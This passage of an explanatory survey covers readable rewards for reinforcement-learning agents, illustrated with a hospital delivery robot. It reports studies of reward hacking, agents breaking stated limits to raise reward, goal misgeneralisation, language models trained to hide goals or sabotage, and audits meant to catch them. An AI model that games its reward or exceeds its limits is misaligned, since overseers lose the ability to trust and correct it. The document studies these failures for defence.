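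Malomgré and Simoens published this in a conference track for speculative ideas. They illustrate it with a toy example in which the audit finds and repairs one false peak in the reward, but they don't report testing whether overseers could find or fix faults this way. They also acknowledge that rewards that compare each situation with stored examples are easy to edit but work poorly on complex inputs, while deep networks handle such inputs better but can lose other knowledge when edited.

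Their plan for using the learned reward also raises the problem of penalties again. They would add the reward through potential shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, to avoid disturbing the agent's main task. But if the best policy for that task is to drive through the crowd, shaping won't change that. For unsafe policies they propose a hard penalty instead, and someone would have to make sure it was large enough.

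### When the limit has to be outside the reward

A penalty is suitable when the hospital wants a trade-off. For example, a little noise near the patients' rooms may be worth a faster delivery, and nobody needs a guarantee about the noise. A constraint on the average is better when the hospital wants to limit how often something happens and expects the other rewards to change. Both methods act through training, and a trained policy can depart from its reward, so neither method can stop the robot when it is about to hit someone.

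The hospital needs a limit that works while the robot is running if a single violation would be unacceptable, if it can't predict which rewards or surroundings the robot will meet, or if it can't test the policy well enough to trust it. Engineers can remove the dangerous action from the robot's options, cap its speed in the motor controller, or add a shield, which is software that checks each action and replaces the unsafe ones. The limit can be very easy to read, such as "closed to robots from two until four".

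Explanations can help engineers decide where to put a shield. In *xSRL*, Shefin, Rahman and colleagues trained one network to estimate an agent's future task reward and another to estimate its future safety costs, without changing the agent. They added both estimates to a graph of the agent's behaviour, used the graph to find risky states, and attacked the agent there. Interfering with half of its steps reduced its safety by about 72%. They then added a shield and a separate safe policy, which made the agent much safer without retraining. In their user study, people understood this graph about as accurately as an older version without the risk estimates, so its advantage was in finding and repairing faults.

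A shield has to detect danger. The risk estimates in *xSRL* were off by up to a third, so an engineer who set a threshold from such estimates would need to leave a margin. The shield also needs a safe action to substitute for the dangerous one. Stopping is usually safe for a delivery robot in a corridor, but not in front of a fire door.

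## Does knowing the reward tell you what the agent will do?

An engineer adds a shield in case the robot doesn't do what its reward suggests. That can happen even if everyone can read the reward. The reward may favour the wrong behaviour without anyone noticing, the robot may find a high-scoring behaviour that nobody foresaw, or it may learn a goal that matched the reward only in training.

### Rewards that experts misread

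Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined rewards from 19 papers on training self-driving cars, ten of them in detail. They compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. The researchers could calculate the total reward for both cars under nine of the ten rewards, and under seven of those the car that crashed got the higher total.

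These rewards were transparent. All eight teams that described their design process had written a weighted sum and adjusted it until the car drove satisfactorily. Small rewards along the way can outweigh the penalty for a crash, but this fault appears only when someone adds up the rewards over a whole drive.

Knox and colleagues also calculated how much risk each reward allows. If G is the total for a trip and p is the share of trips that succeed, driving and staying parked are worth the same when:

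G(parked) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

Suppose the hospital robot earns 0 points for staying in its dock. Under its original reward, a corridor trip earns 7.6 points without a collision and −12.4 with one, so on average the robot gains by setting off as long as it hits someone on fewer than 38% of its trips. A manager reading "−20 for hitting a person" probably wouldn't guess that figure.

By this measure, none of the nine driving rewards required a car to be safer than a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest, driving beat staying parked for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as that driver. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

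One argument for a low crash penalty is that an agent that is just learning to drive crashes constantly, so a realistic penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves, which means an overseer would have to know which version of the reward they were reading. The overseer would also need to know the discount factor, time step and rules for ending a drive, but only one of the ten papers fully described these and its reward.

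Experts make similar mistakes with much simpler rewards. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience to write a reward consisting of four numbers. The agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can't eat while thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step.

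Twenty-five of the 30 wrote a reward that worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners. Only 14 wrote one that also worked when they were in opposite corners.

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy for this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the best state gets the most points and the worst gets the fewest. If the food is nine steps away, an agent lucky enough to arrive before it gets thirsty earns about 2.7 points on the way and 10 while eating, then loses 9 on the thirsty walk back. That makes 3.7 points in 28 steps, while drinking for 28 steps earns about 5.

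Most of the experts (83%) had ranked the states from good to bad in this way. Only 30% said anything about how the rewards would accumulate.

Choosing between finished rewards is hard too. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of grid and showed 11 practitioners two rewards at a time, along with an expert's ranking of 12 recordings. The practitioners picked the reward that trained the better agent 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One said it was "very hard to just look at the reward function" and work out what would happen.

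The specialists were right 93% of the time when they also saw a score for how well each reward's ranking of the recordings agreed with the expert's. The test favored that score, because the "expert" ranking came from the same measure that decided which agent was better. Still, 65% without the score is a poor result for specialists reading four numbers.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) had already proposed treating a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, and interpreting it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. The drop from 25 working rewards to 14 supports that view.

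### Points for getting closer

Designers often add shaping rewards, which give an agent points for progress as well as success. Nearly all the experts in Booth and colleagues' study did so, although the task didn't require it. Knox and colleagues found shaping rewards in at least 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state example to show how badly this can go. In a hospital version, a robot waits in its dock, and at each step there an urgent order has a 1% chance of arriving. When one arrives, the robot spends one step at the ward door and one handing over the medicine, then returns to the dock. It earns 100 points for the handover, loses 1 point for each step at the door because it blocks the way, and loses nothing for waiting in the dock.

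An engineer changes the reward for being at the door from −1 to +5 to speed up learning. The table shows the average points per step for two policies.

| Policy | Intended reward | Reward with points for progress |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver each order | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Wait at the door forever | −1.00 | 5.00 |

The new reward makes the worst possible policy the best one. An overseer could easily approve the change, because reaching the door is a step towards delivering the medicine.

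Marklund and colleagues describe the faulty reward as a mixture, up to scale and a constant:

(1 − β) r + β V

Here r is the intended reward, V is the value a state has because of the rewards it leads to, and β is the degree of confusion between the two. They prove that in their example even a small fixed β leaves the agent stuck halfway if the final reward is large enough and the chance to earn it is rare enough. They expect the same problem in other tasks where the agent can't return to the rewarding state often but can linger in a state that merely leads there. In tasks without these features, the confusion may do much less harm.

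Rewards learned from people's choices are prone to this fault. Someone comparing two recordings may prefer the one that ends closer to the goal because they expect success to follow. The usual method treats that expectation as reward already earned. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single moves this way, the reward learned from unlimited data is V plus a constant. They cite an agent that played the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward. It had to cross a ladder and collect a key to finish the level, but it stayed on the top rung.

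Potential shaping would avoid the problem, but the experts who add points by hand mostly don't use it. Knox and colleagues examined eight papers with such points in detail, and none of them discussed a guarantee of this kind.

### High scores from unexpected behaviour

In reward hacking, which is much the same as specification gaming, an agent exploits a gap between its reward and the intended task. A reader may check every line of the reward function and still miss the gap, because finding it requires imagining behaviour that a sensible person would not think to try.

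Researchers from Anthropic, its fellows programme and the University of Edinburgh measured this in simulated robots for *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026). Language models wrote rewards as short Python programs, software trained policies on them, and the language models revised the programs after seeing the results. The researchers scored the policies with each benchmark's own reward, and two of them rated videos of the behaviour.

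On a benchmark for humanoid robots, 9 of 67 policies scored above 75%, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Robots that were supposed to walk or crawl flailed about instead. To check whether training alone had caused this, the researchers wrote two scripts by hand, one that made the robot hop while facing backwards and one that made it rock in place. Both scored about as well as the trained policies, so the loophole was in the benchmark's reward.

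Another policy controlled a robot that scratches a patient's itch. It scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point the robot pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

The study is very small, with only two raters, both also authors, though it is easy to see that a robot rocking in place isn't walking. The ratings also show a limit of watching the agent. The raters' judgements of whether a policy had completed its task correlated with the benchmark's score at 0.78 for simple arm movements but only 0.36 for the care robots. Success in the care tasks depends on things like contact force that a video doesn't show, so a hospital would need a force sensor as well as an observer.

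The reward for a coding agent can be as simple as 1 point if the tests pass. The developers keep the tests hidden, but *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) points out that passing them only approximates a correct fix, and that an agent may find the known solution in its environment instead of working it out. When Cursor, which makes coding tools, compared a standard test set-up with a stricter one, Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate fell from 91% to 82%. Cursor concludes that reward hacking is far more common in newer models than in older ones.

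Training on rewards may itself encourage reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version given further reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports their exploit rates as 0.6% and 13.9% respectively, but calls the evidence suggestive and warns against pooling such rates across different tests. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in simple grid games with a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. The models scored well on the reward but badly on the safety objective, and reinforcement learning didn't correct this.

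### The right reward and the wrong goal

Even when the reward is correctly specified, an agent can show goal misgeneralisation, in which it remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that coincided with the reward only in training.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which it earned its reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past the coin to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training, so an overseer could not have worked out from the reward which of them the agent had learned.

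The self-driving car and the dogs were examples of the reverse case, where several rewards fit the same behaviour. A hospital robot that always delivered to a desk beside a window could learn to drive to the window rather than the desk, and nobody would know until someone moved the desk.

A more recent experiment, reported in *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026), shows agents carrying habits from training into new work. Language model agents completed simulated jobs under stated limits, such as a maximum number of calls to an outside service. The reward accurately measured how much work an agent did, but the agent could do more work by exceeding the limit. Only a quarter of the training tasks made this possible. After 128 training updates, the agent broke the rules to increase its reward in 97.9% of its attempts at one task.

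Shen trained a second agent with a penalty for any violation, then gave both agents 32 new tasks with a different kind of rule, which required up-to-date evidence. Both completed all the work, but the agent trained with the penalty did so without a violation 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the other. An overseer who looked only at how much work they completed on these tasks couldn't have told them apart.

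Breaking the rules was rewarded in training, so this isn't goal misgeneralisation in the strict sense. It still means that an overseer should ask which rewards and tasks an agent was trained on, as well as what is rewarded in its current job.

### Testing the policy on chosen cases

One way to address these problems is to test the policy directly. Brown, Schneider and Niekum (2021) proposed value alignment verification, which works like a driving test and checks an agent's goals with as few questions as possible. The examiner picks situations in which an agent with the wrong goal would have to act differently from one with the right goal.

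The four rewards that fitted the car's recordings show how few questions this can take.

| Reward | A dog crosses alone | A plastic bag blows past |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for pedestrians | Drives on | Drives on |
| Stop for pedestrians with dogs | Drives on | Drives on |
| Stop for pedestrians or dogs (intended) | Stops | Drives on |
| Stop for any object | Stops | Stops |

A car that stops for the dog and ignores the bag passes the test, because only the intended reward, out of the four, produces both answers. This assumes that the car acts optimally for one of them. A neural network might stop for dogs by day and miss them at night, and the two questions wouldn't reveal that.

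Muslimani and colleagues add that the method gives only a pass or a fail, and needs the correct reward for comparison. A hospital that already had the correct reward would have used it for training. Mahmud and colleagues question the agent about its reward in selected states, instead of watching what it does there. Their questions can reveal the car's low weight on dogs, but can't detect the problem in an agent like the one in CoinRun, whose reward was correct.

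Reward bars may do better here, because they show the agent's own forecasts. If an agent in CoinRun had a separate bar for the coin, that bar might be tall near the right-hand wall even with no coin there, which would expose the mistake before the agent acted on it. The experiments with reward bars have not tested this prediction. The forecasts themselves can also be wrong, as when one agent in CliffWorld forecast gold that it would never have collected.

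### Searching for a hidden goal

Auditors of language models face a harder version of the problem because they may not know what kind of fault to look for. Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a goal and keep it secret, and challenged teams of human researchers to find it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes giving the same challenge to AI investigators, which could talk to the model, search its training data, and use interpretability tools to examine its internal activity.

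A single investigator found the goal 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early guesses, so Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The training data search and the interpretability tools were key to success. Anthropic had also used this challenge while developing the investigators, so these rates may overstate their ability.

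*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test with 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An AI investigator could make ten guesses about each model. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with conversation alone and 58.0% with the best extra tool, which used another model to generate many varied openings for the audited model to continue. Interpretability tools helped with some models but did worse than the best conversational tools.

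Auditing works better when nobody has trained the model to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI auditor identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company openly, and flagged neither of two harmless ones.

Knowing the reward should make an audit easier. An auditor who knows that a chatbot earned points for agreeing with patients can test for flattery first, instead of trying 14 possibilities. Anthropic's challenge supports this indirectly, because investigators benefited from searching the training data, which, like a reward, gave them information about what had shaped the model. But none of these audits compared investigators who knew a reward with investigators who didn't. The behaviours in AuditBench came from example conversations and invented documents, so there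 was no reward for them that an auditor could have read.

Auditors can sometimes read a model's written reasoning too, which is useful evidence about the policy. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that 72% of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, so more than a quarter lacked this evidence.

### What a readable reward is evidence of

In a small, fully known environment, the reward is strong evidence about the best policy because a computer can work out that policy from the reward. Booth and colleagues computed policies this way to find which of the experts' rewards failed, but even experts rarely worked out the policies reliably in their heads.

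Agents trained on the same reward can still learn different policies. Booth and colleagues trained agents on one four-number reward with two discount factors, 1,000 times each. With a discount factor of 0.8, the agents spent about 94,000 of their 400,000 training steps not hungry. With 0.99, they spent about 13,000. Across 5,196 rewards, the best-to-worst rankings under these two discount factors were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07). An overseer who knew the reward but not the training settings would have had little idea how well the agent would do.

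So a readable reward is good evidence of what training pushed the agent towards, but much weaker evidence of what the agent will do. It is most useful for deciding what to test. For the hospital robot, the tests might look like this.

| Possible fault | Test | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| The reward favours the wrong behaviour | Compare the totals for staying in the dock, a safe trip and a trip with a collision | The full reward, the discount factor and the rules for ending a trip |
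| A strange behaviour scores well | Watch the highest-scoring trips, and count near-collisions and measure contact force separately | Sensors and logs that don't feed into the reward |
| The robot has learned a stand-in for the goal | Move the desk, block the usual route, or send the robot to an unfamiliar ward | A safe place to run the trained policy |

The hospital can do the first test on paper before it trains the robot, and that test alone would have caught seven of the nine driving rewards. The other two tests require the trained policy, so the hospital has to repeat them whenever the engineers retrain the robot, even if the reward hasn't changed.

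## Do reward explanations help people find and correct a wrong reward?

Comparing the total rewards for a parked car and a crashed one would have exposed most of the faulty driving rewards, but someone would still have had to fix them. Correcting a reward takes repeated rounds in which the agent shows people its reward, or the part that is uncertain, and they respond with a demonstration, a choice or a new weight. Software then refits the reward, and someone tests whether it's closer to what people want.

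An explanation can help people notice a fault in the reward. It can also help the software interpret their feedback, because the explanation indicates what they were focusing on. The experiments below measure the reward that results from this feedback, so they test more than whether people feel they understand the agent.

### Finding what the demonstrations left out

Suppose a porter teaches the hospital robot by steering it along a ward five times. The porter keeps it about a metre from visitors every time, but its distance from the patients' doors varies between 30 centimetres and 2 metres. The porter may not care about that distance, or may have been too busy watching the visitors to think about it.

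Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, show why the recordings can't settle this. In their model, the probability that a person demonstrates path τ is:

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ_i β_i θ_i φ_i(τ))

Here φ_i(τ) is the total of feature i, such as distance from the doors, along the path. The weight θ_i is how much that feature matters to the person, and β_i is how consistently the person attends to it. Only the product β_iθ_i affects the probability, so the evidence is the same whether the feature doesn't matter to the person or the person overlooked it.

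The software can at least work out which features to ask about, because people keep a feature steady when they attend to it. Suppose the robot's closest distances to a visitor on five trips are 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 metres, a variance of 0.005. Its distances from the doors on the same trips are 0.3, 1.5, 0.8, 2.0 and 0.4 metres, a variance of 0.535.

A variance of 0.535 might still be normal for doors. The software therefore simulates demonstrators who care about each feature and others who ignore it, and records how much the feature varies in each case. If a variance of 0.535 is nine times as likely when the demonstrator ignores the doors, and both cases seemed equally likely beforehand, there is a 90% chance that the porter ignored them. A language model also filters out features that most people would consider irrelevant to the task.

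The robot then names the neglected feature and asks for more demonstrations. When the software refits the reward, it relies on the old demonstrations for the features the porter attended to and on the new ones for the doors. Without this weighting, if a porter concentrating on the doors steered closer to visitors, as may happen, the software would infer that visitors matter less.

### Twelve people and a mug of coffee

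Merker and colleagues tested this with 12 people, who guided a real robot arm by hand as it carried a mug across a table. Everyone knew the four aims, which were to keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from a laptop and from people. The researchers began with a fixed set of demonstrations that neglected one aim, either the distance from people or the distance from the laptop. Each participant then gave three new demonstrations for each gap in each of three conditions:

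- With no guidance, the robot simply asked for demonstrations.
- In the rollout condition, people first watched the robot do the task using its current reward.
- In the explanation condition, an experimenter read out that the robot was uncertain about the neglected feature.

The outcome was the change in normalised reward. Normalised reward is the true reward of the paths that rank highly under the learned reward, as a fraction of the range between the best and worst test paths.

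| Request | Weighting in the refit | Change in normalised reward |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | No | −0.018 |
| Watch the robot first | No | −0.016 |
| Name the neglected feature | Yes | +0.021 |
| Name the neglected feature | No | −0.017 |

Naming the feature and weighting the demonstrations did better than either alternative (p < .001), though the gain over no guidance was only 0.039, about 4% of the range. Asking people for more demonstrations without telling them what to focus on made the reward slightly worse.

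The last row shows that without the weighting, the demonstrations people gave after an explanation lowered the reward about as much as the unguided ones. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, as if everyone had concentrated on the right feature, the explanation condition still did best, but the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ .183). Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest benefit from better demonstrations. The clearer benefit is that an explanation gives the software a reason to assume that people attended to a particular feature.

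People followed the request. When the robot asked about distance from people, participants' average distances from the laptop varied 3.36 times as much as with no guidance, which suggests they were paying less attention to the laptop. But the average score for distance from people hardly changed (0.418 compared with 0.412). Some participants demonstrated a comfortable working distance, while others kept the arm as far away as possible. They knew from the feature's name which feature was the problem, but not what the robot had got wrong about it.

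In the rollout condition, people had to work out from the robot's behaviour which aim its training had neglected, which is close to detecting a planted fault. They often picked the wrong aim. Even so, five of the 12 participants preferred watching the robot, and five preferred the explanation. The explanation also didn't significantly reduce workload (25.6 out of 100, compared with 28.1 for no guidance), probably because people still had to move the same arm the same number of times.

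### Asking for choices instead of demonstrations

In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had people choose between two paths at a time, which takes less physical effort than giving demonstrations. Before the first question, the software keeps the weights it estimated from the demonstrations for features that people taught well, discards its estimates for neglected features, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. The researchers call the result the informed prior. The software then asks the question expected to reduce its uncertainty most. Since most of the uncertainty is now about the neglected features, the two paths tend to differ in those features.

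With simulated people, the informed prior improved the reward over the standard method by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The researchers then recruited 12 people and tested all four combinations of prior and explanation. For every combination, each person answered ten questions about each of two gaps.

The informed prior and the explanation each led to a better reward (both p < .001), and they reinforced each other (p = .002). The explanation also made the questions easier to answer and reduced workload (p = .002). But people didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn and had no significant preference among the four versions.

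This experiment separates the effect of the explanation from that of the prior, but not from that of how the software interprets the answers. Once the robot asks people to focus on one feature, the software treats their choices as depending only on that feature. As with the demonstrations, some of the improvement may come from this assumption rather than from better choices.

The assumption can also make the reward worse. In simulations with one neglected feature, the explanation helped at first, but the reward got worse as the questions continued. The software limits the weights so that their squares add up to no more than 1, so if the weight for distance from people rises to 0.8, the squares of all the other weights can add up to only 0.36. The answers keep increasing the named feature's weight but don't show how to balance it against the laptop. One participant had the same difficulty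 and wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature.

Without the informed prior, simulated people who received a correct explanation eventually produced worse rewards than those who received none. Real people did better with the explanation, at least over ten questions, possibly because simulated people weigh every feature perfectly without an explanation and so gain little from being told which features to focus on.

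### Tests that a reward has to pass

Merker and colleagues' software tells people where it is uncertain. But a learned reward can also be wrong without any sign of uncertainty, like the car that learned to stop for pedestrians with dogs but not for dogs alone. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, designed a loop for such cases in 2023:

1. From ranked recordings, the software estimates how probable each candidate reward is and selects the most probable.
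2. A tester picks situations from the recordings and asks for an explanation of the reward in each. The software shows the reward and how much each feature contributes to it.
3. The tester approves or rejects each explanation. After a rejection, the software shows the explanation that another candidate would give, and the tester chooses the better of the two. The tester can also write the correct explanation.
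4. The software rules out candidates that conflict with these answers, and the loop repeats until a reward passes every test.

Familiar situations are enough to reveal the car's low weight on dogs.

Mahmud and colleagues prove that when a reward is a weighted sum of features, one explanation written by the tester can be enough to correct it. The explanation is the gradient, which is how much the reward changes when each feature changes. For a weighted sum, the gradient is the list of weights, so a tester who can write it already knows the right reward and hardly needs the loop.

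Choosing the better of two explanations is more realistic. Each choice rules out half of the candidates on average, so the number of choices needed to rule out x% of them is:

k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

Seven choices would rule out 99%. The proof assumes that the explanations point in random directions, which may not be true in practice. The experiments used 64 choices for weighted sums and 256 for neural networks.

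The table shows the average reward that agents earned in new environments after training on the learned rewards. The middle columns show results for rewards learned from choices between explanations.

| Task | No explanations | Gradients | Saliency maps | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid water | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Stop for people and dogs | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
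| Avoid lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Choose a safe route | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| Collect coins | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

Feedback on gradients almost closed the gap to the true reward in four of the five tasks. More recordings couldn't do this, because recordings from the same source never included the new situations. The ordinary method's accuracy stopped improving after 128 ranked recordings for weighted sums and 1,024 for neural networks.

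In the dog task, feedback on saliency maps produced a much worse reward than no feedback. These maps show the size of a feature's effect but not its sign, so a tester can confirm that dogs matter without confirming that the car should stop for them. With six features, up to 64 sets of weights would produce the same map. *REVEALE*, an earlier version of the work by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, reports the same failure, with the average reward falling from −6.10 to −13.50. So correct feedback can make the reward worse if the explanation leaves out something important.

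Mahmud and colleagues don't report using any human testers. Their proofs assume that every answer is correct, and the feedback in their experiments appears to come from software that knew the true reward. The results therefore show that correct answers about explanations contain enough information to repair a reward, but not that a person could supply those answers. A human tester would have to compare dozens of lists of numbers and notice that the weight on dogs was too low.

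### A repair without explanations

People can also correct a reward without seeing it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a hand-written reward and add a learned correction g to each step:

repaired reward = written reward + g(s, a, s′)

The method trains an agent on the current reward and pairs its attempts with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers. A judge chooses the better attempt in each pair. The software then refits the reward correction to these choices and trains the agent again.

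Suppose the hospital robot's written reward gives 9 points to a trip on which it tailgates visitors and 8 to a politer trip by an older robot. A nurse prefers the polite trip. The software could raise the score for politeness or lower the one for tailgating. It favours lowering the tailgating score, on the assumption that most reward hacking happens because the written reward gives some bad behaviour too many points. When the written reward already ranks two trips as the nurse does, the method discourages any change.

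The researchers tested this on four simulated tasks. In one, automated cars rewarded for average speed had learned to block a motorway slip road so that other vehicles couldn't join. The others involved lockdown rules in a pandemic, insulin doses and watering tomatoes. Over three training runs per task, the method matched or beat every alternative that learned from the same number of choices, and its agents outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks.

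The judge sees only the agent's behaviour, with no explanations. In the experiments, the judge was software that chose according to the true reward. Judging behaviour alone can therefore be enough to repair a reward, at least when the judge is reliable and the agent's bad behaviour appears in the attempts the judge sees.

The repair also makes the reward harder to read. The correction is a neural network, so an overseer can now read only the written part of the reward, which was wrong. A summary of where the correction is largest might help engineers see what to rewrite, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test one. Engineers would also have to keep checking the trained agent, because in the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the agent worse.

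### A score for engineers

Engineers who tune a reward by hand need to know whether each change is an improvement. Muslimani and colleagues designed the score that helped practitioners choose between two finished rewards. Its formula counts pairs of recordings:

score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the expert agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward ranks as equal, and Y₀ is the number that only the expert ranks as equal. If they agree on 12 pairs and disagree on 3, with no ties, the score is 9/15, or 0.6. Potential shaping, which is harmless, doesn't change the score if all the recordings have the same starting conditions.

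Tuning a reward is harder than choosing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight reward weights for a version of Lunar Lander. All of them could see 15 pairs of clips, an expert's choice for each pair, and each clip's total reward under the current weights. Six of them also saw the score.

Agents trained on the final rewards of those six landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference is uncertain because the standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points and the p-value of .042 comes from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would probably not reach the usual significance threshold. The practitioners who saw the score also reported about 30% less workload, but they still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

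The score only summarizes comparisons that the other group could have made pair by pair. It is not an explanation, because it doesn't show which weight is wrong. If the result holds in a larger study, it would suggest that practitioners struggle to combine the evidence they already have, and that an explanation that only gives them more numbers may not help much.

### Correcting the person

Sometimes the agent's reward is right and the person has misunderstood the task. Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes built a robot for this situation in *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The robot has the full reward and infers which parts a person is missing from their moves, assuming that people act sensibly given what they know. It then finds the one missing part that would most improve the person's play if they learned it, and tells them if the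 benefit outweighs the interruption.

The researchers tested the robot with 26 people on a colour version of Sudoku, which each person solved together with the robot. When a person was about to place a block that would make the puzzle impossible, the robot interrupted. One group heard only that the move would lead to failure, while the other also heard which rule it would eventually break. (People who made no such mistakes heard nothing.)

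Eight of ten games ended in failure when participants received only a warning, compared with two of ten when they also received a reason. A gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the reason made no difference. The researchers hadn't planned to compare failures, so the result should be checked in another study, but participants' comments support it. One participant ignored the warning because "it did not give details regarding the wrong step".

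It's less clear that the robot corrected anyone's understanding of the reward. Participants had learned the rules and practised them on small puzzles before the game. They probably knew that a row couldn't repeat a colour but hadn't seen that a particular move would force a repetition later. If so, the explanation helped them plan ahead rather than teaching them the goal.

The method also can't handle a person who believes in a reward that doesn't exist. It becomes impractical as the number of reward parts grows, because a person might know any combination of them, and six parts already give 64 combinations. A bigger problem for oversight is that the method assumes the robot is right. A hospital robot with too small a comfort penalty would treat a nurse's justified objection as a gap in the nurse's knowledge and try to correct the nurse.

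### When the explanation is wrong

The people in these experiments always received correct explanations. Merker and colleagues named the neglected feature themselves in both studies, and the Sudoku robot had worked out every solution in advance. That was a reasonable way to test whether correct explanations help, but a hospital would have to rely on software that sometimes names the wrong feature.

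Suppose the porter neglected the doors in the first demonstrations, but the robot asks about visitors. The porter's new demonstrations concentrate on visitors and may be even more careless about the doors. When the software refits the reward, it gives less weight to the old demonstrations' good evidence about visitors, and it still treats their careless distances from the doors as a preference. As a result, the porter's cooperation makes the reward worse.

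Merker and colleagues' simulations show part of this downside. When the software misclassified a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded a correct weight. This made the reward worse before the first question, and it stayed worse until the answers replaced the lost information.

A more open question would reduce the risk. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could start by naming the features it is uncertain about and asking whether they matter. The porter could then reply that visitors were fine and the doors were the problem. In the experiments, people could only demonstrate or choose, so they had no way to tell the robot that it had asked about the wrong thing.

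The final test also has to use situations that weren't used in the correction. Mahmud and colleagues' loop stops when the reward passes every test, but by then the software has used the answers to refit the reward. A reward could pass all the tests and still be wrong about something they don't cover. The hospital should therefore hold back some situations, such as a visitor in a wheelchair or a ward with its doors open, and test the reward on them only after the correction is finished.

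## Do explanations help people know when to rely on an agent and when to step in?

Once the hospital has corrected the robot's reward and put it to work, the nurses have to decide for each trip whether to let it go ahead. An explanation could easily make them trust the robot more without improving these decisions. The goal is calibrated reliance, which means letting the good trips continue and stopping the bad ones.

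### Agreement and accuracy

Suppose a robot picks the right route on 80 of 100 trips, and a nurse can approve or overrule each choice. For simplicity, assume that overruling a wrong choice always corrects it and overruling a right choice always makes it wrong. The table compares three versions of the robot: one that gives no explanation, one that gives a fluent justification that makes every choice sound reasonable, and one that gives an explanation that makes mistakes easy to spot.

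| | No explanation | Fluent justification | Explanation that exposes mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choices approved | 68 | 72 | 76 |
| Right choices overruled | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong choices approved | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| Wrong choices overruled | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Agreement with the robot | 76 | 88 | 80 |
| Trips that go well | 80 | 76 | 92 |

The fluent justification raises the nurse's agreement from 76 trips to 88, so a hospital that measured only agreement would count it as a success. But the nurse approves twice as many wrong choices, and four fewer trips go well. The explanation that exposes mistakes raises agreement by only four trips, yet twelve more trips go well.

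Accuracy can mislead too. Suppose an explanation makes the nurse 10 percentage points more likely to approve any choice, right or wrong. The nurse would then approve 76 right choices and 10 wrong ones, so 86 trips would go well instead of 80. Accuracy would rise only because most of the robot's choices are right. The nurse would be no better at telling right choices from wrong ones and would approve more wrong ones. Researchers studying reliance therefore have to report separately what people do with right choices and with wrong ones.

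### Taking over, accepting an update and choosing an agent

*"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) describes a person who can take over from an agent at any step. Each takeover lasts a fixed number of steps and carries a fixed penalty, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the expected reward by more than the penalty. For example, if calling a nurse away to steer the hospital robot carries a penalty of 1 point and raises the trip's expected reward by 0.6 points, the nurse should leave the robot alone.

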